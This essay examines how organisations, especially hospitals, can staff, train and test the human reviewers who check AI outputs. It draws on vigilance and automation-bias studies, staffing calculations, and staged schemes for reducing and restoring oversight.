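One person rarely has the knowledge to do all the checking. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which doctors judge individual outputs while somebody else monitors the system's overall technical performance. The paper also summarises four conditions from earlier research. Overseers need to understand the system and the consequences of intervening, have the power to change what happens, be in control of their own actions (not exhausted or under threat, for example) and be motivated to do the job properly. The Baltimore County reviewers seem to have lacked only the power to change what happens. They could cancel an alert inside Omnilert but could not stop a principal who hadn't seen the cancellation. WMAR-2 News reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control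 of an alert once the police are involved.

A hospital should choose reviewers who could do the task without the system. Trained reviewers without medical qualifications can check only narrower points, such as whether the software read the correct wrist. Reviewers should train on cases with known answers, including some that the software got wrong. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires Australian agencies to ensure that operators understand "when, why, and how to intervene". Agencies must also assess whether the oversight works, and the standard suggests that watching people use the system may reveal more than surveying them.

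The hospital should record who has completed the training. Baltimore County told investigators that administrators had received in-person Omnilert training before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm this.

Reviewers also need the source evidence. A radiologist should see the original X-ray, the doctor's reason for ordering it and earlier images, as well as the software's marked-up copy. In Britain, the College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* tells forces that staff need to know what data an output comes from to decide how to use it. Source evidence is often private, so access to it is limited. The Australian standard allows only authorised users to do human review, so a hospital has to arrange access for its stand-in reviewers before they are needed.

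The College of Policing advises forces to appoint a product manager who watches for drift and other problems after the system enters normal use. Somebody also has to watch for supplier upgrades that could affect performance. Chief constables are accountable for the systems they authorise, and each force's policy must set the level of human oversight and quality assurance for each system. A hospital could divide the work similarly, with a named manager for the system and a medical director answerable for the decision to use it. European law will also require hospitals to assign competent overseers once the delayed duties apply.

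Someone on duty must be able to stop the system without asking permission. In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less direction, so that authorised staff can watch them in real time, adjust what they do, and pause or stop them. The same power is useful for simpler systems. A radiologist who notices at 2 a.m. that the software is attaching results to the wrong patients should not have to wait for a manager. Restarting is less urgent, so the hospital can require both the manager and an independent assessor to agree to it.

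Stopping a system can cause problems elsewhere, so the College of Policing tells forces to work out beforehand how a shutdown would affect their other systems. If a hospital's software also sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays, switching it off removes that ordering, and an urgent case may wait behind less urgent ones.

The hospital must also settle who may overrule a reviewer. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer asks whether the principal had the authority to override the cancellation, while Omnilert says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Omnilert's rule is too strict if it leaves no way to respond to new information. A principal who sees a gun in person should call the police, even if reviewers have cancelled the alert. A better rule would require new evidence to reopen a cancelled alert, and anyone who merely disagrees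 about the old picture would have to speak to a reviewer first.

All these roles need named deputies with the same training and access. The Kenwood alert came in the evening, when the school resource officer had to pass the report to the local precinct. An organisation should rehearse its procedure at hours when the usual people are away, including what to do if a reviewer doesn't answer.

### Who judges whether the system is accurate

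A supplier knows its system best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result, which gives it a motive to present its results favourably. One supplier, Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, paid for a test report that it promoted as "fully independent", according to Louisville Public Media (2023). It also had to retract a claim that the British government had validated its product, as 404 Media's *Shareholders Sue AI Weapon-Detecting Company* reports.

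Customers may have no other figures unless they keep their own. Fortune (2025) reports that companies selling school surveillance software closely guard their false-alert rates. In Lawrence, Kansas, a program called Gaggle, which scans students' accounts for signs of danger, flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials decided that almost two-thirds of them were no cause for concern, including over 200 from homework. The public learned this because the district had recorded its decisions and the Associated Press requested the records.

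A manager whose budget benefits from fewer reviewers shouldn't judge accuracy alone. Even an honest manager may prefer the follow-up period in which the software looks best. The reviewers shouldn't have the last word either, since their jobs may depend on the answer. Both have knowledge that the assessment needs, but somebody without a stake in the staffing decision should draw the audit sample, settle disputed cases and report the result. In a hospital, this could be a clinical audit team working with a radiologist from another hospital. British police forces already have ethics committees, and the College of Policing tells them to refer a system back to the committee, or to another form of ethical scrutiny, if its performance breaches a set threshold.

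The Baltimore County case shows what an outside reviewer can add. The district and the police reviewed the incident themselves and promised reminders and retraining. Their public statement did not mention that 15 people had received the alert or that the district lacked records of the original training, both of which the inspector general reported.

### How many reviewers a site needs

The number of reviewers needed for a day's work is

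cases to review × minutes per case ÷ (60 × reading hours per shift), rounded up

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a day, each review takes 3 minutes, and a reviewer can read for 5 hours in a shift. The rest of the shift is for breaks, phone calls and discussing difficult cases. Reviewing every case takes 50 hours a day, so the hospital needs 10 reviewers.

If the system refers 400 cases and the hospital audits 5% of the other 600, reviewers read 430 cases. That takes 21.5 hours of work and requires 5 reviewers. The table shows how sharply the number of reviewers changes with these figures.

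| Situation | Cases reviewed a day | Minutes each | Hours of reading | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 3 | 50 | 10 |
| Referral and a 5% audit | 430 | 3 | 21.5 | 5 |
| The same, with 20% more cases arriving | 516 | 3 | 25.8 | 6 |
| The same, with 500 cases referred instead of 400 | 525 | 3 | 26.3 | 6 |
| The same, with slower reviews | 430 | 4 | 28.7 | 6 |
| 20% more cases and slower reviews | 516 | 4 | 34.4 | 7 |

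If each review takes four minutes and the hospital keeps five reviewers, they can read 375 cases a day and leave 55 unread. After five days, 275 cases are waiting, about 18 hours of work. The reviewers could instead keep up by spending three and a half minutes on cases that need four. That would leave no visible backlog but would probably lead to more mistakes.

Reviews will probably take longer, because the cases a system refers tend to be the difficult ones. The 3-minute average came from all 1,000 cases, most of them easy. If the 400 referred cases take 5 minutes each, the other 600 must average 1 minute 40 seconds. The referred cases and the 30 audits would then take about 34 hours and need 7 reviewers. The hospital would review 57% fewer cases but save only 32% of the reading time. Managers should time reviewers on referred cases before promising to halve the team.

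The referral rate can also be much higher than expected. *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, from CBS News, describes Evolv scanners at 27 high schools in the city of Baltimore, a separate district from the county. About 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, nearly always for a laptop, can or drink container. That is about 4,200 alerts, or 156 per school. If a bag check takes 30 seconds, each school has 78 minutes of work. One person could do that over a day, but if the students all arrive within 40 minutes, each school needs at least two people who do nothing else.

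The hospital needs more reviewers than the formula gives, because some will be absent. If each of five reviewers has a 5% chance of being ill on a given day, the hospital will be at least one reviewer short on more than one day in five. Four reviewers can read 400 cases, which covers the referrals but none of the audit sample. The audit is the hospital's only regular check for misses among the cleared cases, but managers will be tempted to drop it because no patient is waiting for it.

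Even when nobody is ill, the hospital audits only 30 cases a day, so it needs 100 days without an error to show a false omission rate below 0.1%. A sixth reviewer would raise the number of audits to 200 a day and cut the time to 15 days, if reviews still take 3 minutes. This may be the best use of an extra salary during early deployment, since the hospital can't safely reduce its checks until it has this evidence.

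An organisation needs to employ more reviewers than it has on duty, because staff take holidays and attend training. If staff are available for 85% of their working days, having five reviewers on duty every weekday requires six employees, and having five on duty every day of the week requires nine. Having one person monitor the system day and night, in three eight-hour shifts, requires five employees, not counting cover for breaks.

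The hospital also needs a plan for when somebody stops the system. All 1,000 cases then need a human reading, but five reviewers can manage only 500. The hospital could call in other radiologists, postpone the images that can safely wait or send some to a neighbouring hospital. Unless it has arranged one of these in advance, the person who can stop the system will hesitate to do so.

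## Keeping reviewers and monitors effective

A reviewer protects patients only if she notices when the system is wrong. The cost rule for choosing a cut-off assumed a catch rate of 80%, meaning that she corrects 80% of the system's errors. That rate may fall as the system improves and errors become rarer. Attention fades during a long watch, and people overlook things they rarely see, defer to a machine that is usually right, and lose skills they have stopped using.

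### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals the longer they watched. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test to study this. A hand moved around a blank clock face one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps. Young servicemen watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate hardly rose after that.

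A monitor's job is much like Mackworth's task, as the inattentive Uber test driver later showed. A reviewer's job differs because the reviewer must give an answer on every case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested whether attention fades in breast screening, using mammograms from nearly 1.2 million women in England. Two readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so if they tire, they are both tired when they reach the same women's mammograms. The researchers had one reader in some pairs read the batch in a different order, which should have led to more cancers being found if tiredness mattered much. It made no difference to detection. Mackworth's result is therefore a better guide to people who watch a screen or a road than to people who read X-rays.

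The rarity of errors is a bigger problem for reviewers, because people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

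Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images as a single set, in which half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

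Suppose a hospital's reviewers behave like Wolfe's volunteers. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, they miss 16 of the errors. If an update cuts the errors to ten, they miss 30% of those, so three get through instead of the one or two the hospital would expect if reviewers still missed 16%. Patients are still much better off, but the number of errors reaching them falls only about fivefold, while the system's errors fall tenfold.

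### Deferring to a wrong output

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 45%.

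In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far worse than that of any system in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens on an ordinary working day.

A reviewer also has to notice what the system left out. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten British breast screening readers, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. Lunit did not mark the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader recognised 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the program.

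The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the unmarked cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the program and 0.47 times without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers. Readers may have looked at the right place and then dismissed what they saw.

Something similar happened with healthy women whom Lunit had wrongly marked. Readers correctly cleared 21% of them unaided and 39% with the program, although one might expect false marks to cause more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such woman. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on her images unaided, but only two did after seeing Lunit's marks, which carried scores of 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them. But all the readers did the unaided round first, so they might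 have been less inclined to recall anyone the second time. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Language models raise a further difficulty, because they produce both a diagnosis and an argument for it. Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. The course did not prevent this, but the trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether they would have done even worse without it.

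People defer more when an output is harder to check, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can inspect a circled spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis may take as long as making one. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

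There is less evidence from real clinics, and it is less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors who received a chatbot's assessments with notes by doctors who did not. A program used to tell the notes apart did little better than chance, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot wholesale. This is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a seriously wrong assessment. Experiments built around wrong outputs also don't measure the overall effect of an accurate system. RSNA (2025), the North American radiology society, reported an eye-tracking study in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas.

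### When a person lowers the system's accuracy

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times.

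This is a problem for a hospital that plans to keep a reviewer who can change any output as she sees fit. Her changes help while she is more accurate than the system, but may do more harm than good once it becomes more accurate than she is, unless she concentrates on cases where she has information that the system lacks, such as where the patient says it hurts.

Results vary a lot around the average, though, partly because of how the work is arranged. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases and scoring but instructed the model to analyse each case separately from the doctor and then list where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 82% or 85% with this version,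 depending on whether the doctor or the model went first, compared with 75% without it. The model alone still did about as well as the doctors who used it.

### Skills that nobody uses

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators must then take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine running, but they get less practice than operators once did because the machine now handles the routine running. They may also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant, which operators build up over hours when they control it by hand.

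Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene. She also warned that later supervisors of an automated plant would lack the skills that the first ones had learned by running it by hand. The practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed 43 years later had the same fear about junior staff who learn their trade with AI.

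Direct evidence of such a loss in medicine comes mainly from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four centres that had started using AI to highlight growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. It compares procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

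A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over those six months, such as differences in the patients or the season. The team adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a fall, but the study had no comparison group of doctors without AI over the same period. The researchers also noted that centres with higher detection rates at the start fell further. This could mean that good endoscopists have more skill to lose, but chance would produce the same pattern, since a centre with an unusually good quarter will tend to have a more ordinary one next.

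Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they were used to a program alerting them. If so, telling them this might restore their performance quickly, whereas lost skill would need retraining. In either case, they would detect fewer adenomas in patients examined without AI until their performance recovered.

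### Does requiring a person protect anyone?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks these weaknesses undermine many laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight that most of them require. Overseers fail to spot bad outputs, and when they overrule the algorithm they are often wrong. The policies still treat a person's presence as a reason to permit the algorithm, which makes a flawed system look safer without making it safer. An agency can then adopt the system and point to the employee who supervises it, who becomes one of Elish's crumple zones when it fails.

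His argument is strongest against rules that require only a person's presence. The EU AI Act's requirement that suppliers help overseers stay aware of automation bias also looks weak, because 20 hours of training did not protect Qazi's physicians. But poor oversight still has value. Even in the conditions where Evans's radiologists did worst, they found 70% of the cancers, and a hospital that dismissed them for missing 30% would need a better replacement.

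The best reply to Green is that a hospital can test its reviewers just as it tests its software. Green partly makes this reply himself when he proposes that agencies be required to submit evidence that their form of oversight works for public review before they use an algorithm. Under such a rule, a hospital that says "a radiologist checks every image" would also have to report what share of the software's errors its radiologists catch.

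### Measuring a reviewer's catch rate

To test a reviewer, the hospital needs cases it knows the system got wrong. It can collect them from silent running, audits and patients who came back with a fracture the software had missed. It then adds them to the reviewer's ordinary work, with the system's wrong output attached, and counts how many she corrects. She should know that the hospital does this but not which cases are tests, and the test cases must never enter a real patient's record.

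A few dozen cases give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she corrects 16 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. She would have to catch 14 in a row to show a rate above 80%, by the reasoning that gave the rule of three. Individual scores will usually be too uncertain to rank reviewers, but pooled scores can show whether the team is getting worse.

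The result will probably be too high, because planted errors, like any collection of old cases, leave out the ones that nobody noticed.

Another method is to have a second radiologist reread a random sample of the outputs that the reviewer approved. Suppose the reviewer rightly changes ten of 1,000 outputs and approves the other 990. If the second radiologist finds errors in 2% of the sample, the reviewer missed about 20 errors in total, and her catch rate is about ten out of 30, or a third. This method uses real errors, but the second radiologist will overlook some of the same ones, so it too overestimates the reviewer's catch rate.

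Many organisations already have the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. It is easier to get than the catch rate but can't replace it. In the next table, three invented reviewers each check 1,000 outputs and change ten of them.

| | System's errors | Errors she corrected | Correct outputs she changed | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
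| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| Poor system, reviewer who makes it worse | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 0% |

If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The three unknown figures can't be calculated from one known figure. A manager who sees a rate of 1% might conclude that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and both conclusions could be wrong. Sánchez adds that a rate near zero may also come from easy cases or from a workflow that gives reviewers no chance to disagree, while a high rate may come from reviewers dismissing alerts because they are tired of them. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating.

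### The draft European rule for medicine factories

Drug regulators have started to treat the person who checks a model as part of what a company must control. The draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines covers AI. In the consultation text published by PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates, clause 3.3 covers models that inform a human operator's decision. If a company has tested such a model less because a person makes the decision, it must set out the operator's responsibilities and monitor their training and consistent performance "like any other manual process".

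The clause allows a human check to excuse weaker testing, which worries Green, but it calls for evidence about the human in return. It does not set a catch rate or specify how to measure one. *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, from the pharmaceutical training body ECA (unrelated to the pilots' association), notes that companies would also have to keep records of the process and might have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well they have tested the model.

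Annex 1 requires people who inspect vials of sterile medicine by eye to requalify at least once a year. The test uses samples with known defects and takes tiredness into account. Annex 1 also calls for frequent breaks. A company could test the people who check its AI in much the same way, since the jobs are similar.

Annex 22 is not yet binding. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and the EU had not adopted a final text by 5 August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). Scilife, a software supplier, reports that the European Medicines Agency aims to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The wording may still change. For example, the draft would keep language models out of critical manufacturing uses, but GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing that position after companies asked for more flexibility.

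### Judging before seeing the output

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the software's. He calls this the easiest protection against anchoring, the pull of an answer already seen. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders among 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% overall and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better. However, the AI was right more often than the clinicians, so being drawn towards its answers usually helped. Because the researchers did not plant errors, the trial couldn't show whether judging first protects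 people when the AI is wrong.

Having clinicians judge first had a flaw, because the model could see their answers. Its supposedly independent analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when the model went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to hide the doctor's answers from the model too.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested how recording a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who did so were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first seems to make people hold more firmly to their own view, which helps only when the AI is wrong often enough.

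A stronger reason to have a radiologist write down her reading before seeing the system's output is that the hospital can then measure her unaided accuracy and count how often she abandons a correct answer after seeing the output. This record is valuable in early deployment. But writing down a reading first removes most of the time saving, so a hospital might later require it only for a random share of cases.

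### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray machines use software called threat image projection to test screeners by inserting images of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags. If the screener presses the alarm, the software displays a message that it was a test, and if she doesn't, it shows her what she missed. The tests give supervisors a running measure of her catch rate and give her practice on threats she might otherwise never see.

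Planting cases should also raise the share of errors among the cases reviewers see. In the invented hospital, adding 43 planted fractures to the 820 cleared X-rays would raise the share with a fracture from 1.2% to about 6%. Reading the added X-rays would take less than an hour and a half at two minutes each. Wolfe's volunteers missed a far smaller share of targets when targets appeared 10% of the time than when they appeared 1% of the time, so some improvement seems likely. Feedback probably matters too, since Mackworth found that his servicemen kept up their performance when he told them after each jump whether they had caught it.

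It is hard to prove that the planted weapons help screeners find real bombs, because real bombs are so rare. Hospitals can measure the effect of planted cases more easily, because missed fractures are more common. The main dangers are that reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases or that a planted case reaches a surgeon.

### Shorter watches and enough time

Mackworth's servicemen showed no decline when they alternated half an hour at the clock with half an hour of rest. European rules require baggage screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. Buser and colleagues (2023) tested that limit for four months at an international airport, where 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 kept to 20 minutes. With light or normal traffic, the longer sessions did not lower the share of planted threats that screeners found. When traffic was heavy, the screeners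 on longer sessions sped up and missed more.

A fixed limit may therefore matter less than the pace of work. Half an hour is a reasonable starting limit for a monitor who has little to do but watch. A reviewer who isn't rushed may be able to work longer.

Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. Automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, occurred about 7% of the time. A time limit did not make it more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

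Protecting review time means allowing enough time for the slow cases. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. A hospital that allowed 25 seconds for every case would leave too little time for those with the most to check.

Reviewers may also use their time poorly if they spread it evenly across all outputs. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks and the kinds of mistake they knew the AI made. Like referral, this approach also needs an audit sample to catch unfamiliar kinds of mistake.

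### Telling reviewers when to doubt the system

A reviewer could use her time better if she knew which outputs were likely to be wrong. Dratsch suggested showing a confidence level with each output, according to TechTarget. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of this idea with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, which gave seriously wrong advice on three of six cases. One group saw the advice along with the model's general test accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the advice, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

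That is encouraging, but the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may spot such errors more easily than the ones a model makes by itself. If all the models share a mistake, the physician sees a wrong answer marked as correct.

Explanations help less consistently. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made the AI's output discordant. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the AI cut this to about 17%. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. Highlighting shows a radiologist where the AI found something, so they can check that area, but not whether the finding is correct.

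### Regular practice without the system

Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If reviewers are similar, they need to practise whole cases, from finding the fracture to deciding on treatment.

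Sánchez proposes that departments also measure their staff's unaided performance regularly, but admits that nobody yet knows how often or on how many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a department would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and another 820 after. The 19 doctors averaged about 40 each in the first three months. A department can therefore watch for a decline in the whole team, but detecting one in a single doctor would take years.

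Practising without AI can also put real patients at a disadvantage. In a trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, so a patient examined in a practice session may lose that benefit. Radiologists can avoid this problem by practising on stored X-rays with known answers. For colonoscopy, a hospital could have the doctor examine a section of bowel unaided, then switch the program on and look again before withdrawing further. This would take longer, but the patient would get both an unaided and an AI-assisted examination.

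## Reducing checks in stages and restoring them when accuracy falls

Once a hospital has evidence that its software is accurate and its reviewers are alert, it can start reading fewer images. Reducing the checks in stages limits the damage if the evidence is wrong. The table shows four stages for the invented hospital with 1,000 cases a day, where the software refers 400 and clears 600.

| Stage | What the hospital learns | When it can move on | What sends the system back |
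|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: staff work as before and never see the outputs | How accurate the software is on local patients, and how many cases it would refer | The software meets the written accuracy target at a fixed cut-off | A change of cut-off, version or image format restarts the count |
| Full review: reviewers check all 1,000 cases | How reviewers respond to the outputs, and what the software misses | The cleared cases meet the reduction threshold, and the hospital knows its reviewers' catch rate | A technical fault, or serious errors that reviewers also let through |
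| Referral with an audit sample: reviewers check 400 referred cases and 30 random others | Whether misses stay rare once most cleared cases go unread | Audits and patients' later records stay within limits for a long period, such as a year | Too many misses in the audit, one very serious miss, or a major update |
| Audit alone: reviewers check 50 random cases | Whether accuracy holds when the software acts by itself | There is no later stage | The same triggers, or a rise in false alarms |

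Without silent running, a hospital may not discover that a system is less accurate on its own patients than the supplier reported. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The supplier reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from others, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers at Michigan Medicine measured 0.63 on their own patients. By the time they published, hundreds of health systems had installed the model.

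It is easiest to find out what the software misses during full review, because reviewers are already reading the cleared cases. The hospital can work out which cases the referral rule would have left unread and count the fractures among them. Full review collects 5,000 cleared cases in nine days, whereas an audit of 30 a day would take 167 days. Nine days is too short to cover different seasons or reveal rare, severe misses, but two months would provide about 36,000 cleared cases.

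Each step removes more protection than the last, so someone more senior should approve it. When silent running ends, a person still reads every patient's images, so the system's manager can approve the change once an independent assessor has confirmed the results. Ending full review means that no person will read some patients' images, so the medical director, who is accountable for the system's use, should make that decision.

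Under audit alone, the hospital would also act on the software's positive results without a reviewer. British rules don't allow this for X-rays because a person has to sign the report, and hospitals elsewhere may reasonably stay at the referral stage permanently. Audit alone is better suited to low-risk work such as sorting appointment letters.

### Schemes in use and schemes on paper

Recidiviz, an American nonprofit, makes software for probation and parole officers. One of its tools transcribes an officer's meetings with clients and picks out the important information. If the tool records that a client uses drugs when he said he doesn't, he could lose his freedom. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the four phases through which Recidiviz introduces this tool.

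| Phase | Officers testing the tool | Weekly limit | What Recidiviz's reviewers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 meetings | Everything, within two working days |
| 2 | Up to 5 | 50 meetings | Everything, while an automated check runs alongside |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 200 meetings | 10%, including everything the automated check flags |
| 4 | Up to 20 | None | A sample, while the automated check covers everything |

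The weekly limits keep the reviewers' work manageable. At full volume, they read 20 meetings a week in phase 1, 50 in phase 2 and 20 in phase 3, although the tool handles ten times as many meetings in phase 3 as in phase 1. The limits also determine how quickly reviewers can gather evidence of accuracy. To show that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of meetings, they must read 299 meetings without finding a serious error, which takes six weeks at the phase 2 limit. In phase 3 it would take at least 15 weeks, and probably longer, because flagged meetings use up part of the 10% of meetings that reviewers read.

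Recidiviz counts an output as "bad" if it could lead to a wrong official decision, and as "partial" if it has significant inaccuracies that cause hassle without putting the client at risk. The rates of bad and partial outputs must both fall below limits that get stricter with each phase, and a sustained rise in errors sends the tool back one phase. Inagaki gives no figures for these limits, so an outsider can't judge how strict they are.

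The automated check is itself an AI system, which learned from the human reviewers' judgments and may miss the same errors they do. Recidiviz's staff therefore keep reading some of the outputs it rates as good, even after full release. This is referral with an audit sample, and Recidiviz has no later phase in which staff stop reading the flagged outputs.

The other schemes are mostly proposals. *Safe-SDL* (2026) concerns laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. A laboratory would give the system more freedom after it had run without an incident for long enough, "typically hundreds of successful operations". Any incident or breach of a safety limit would automatically return it to closer supervision. The system could advance again only after staff had found the cause and verified the repair.

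Hundreds of operations are weak evidence where an error could start a fire. By the rule of three, 300 clean operations show only that the incident rate is below 1%, so a laboratory running 50 operations a day could still have an incident every two days. But the proposal also relies on a separate layer of software that simulates each step and blocks unsafe ones. In one example, the AI planned to add a catalyst all at once, and the simulation predicted a spike to 300°C. The safety software rejected the plan, and the AI revised it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Sending the system back to an earlier stage after it breaches a limit is also sensible, since breaches should be more common than accidents and so give an earlier warning.

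Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels for medical software. The software first only raises alerts, then prepares recommendations for a person to review, and eventually acts by itself on a few defined tasks under continued supervision. Unlike Recidiviz's phases, which limit how much of the software's work goes unread, these levels limit what the software may do. A hospital could use both, for example by letting software clear normal wrist images while reviewers still read every spine image.

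Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest measures for deciding when software is ready for the next level, including the override rate. They set no thresholds and describe the measures as a starting point for further research. The override rate would also be a poor guide unless the hospital had measured what share of the software's errors its reviewers catch.

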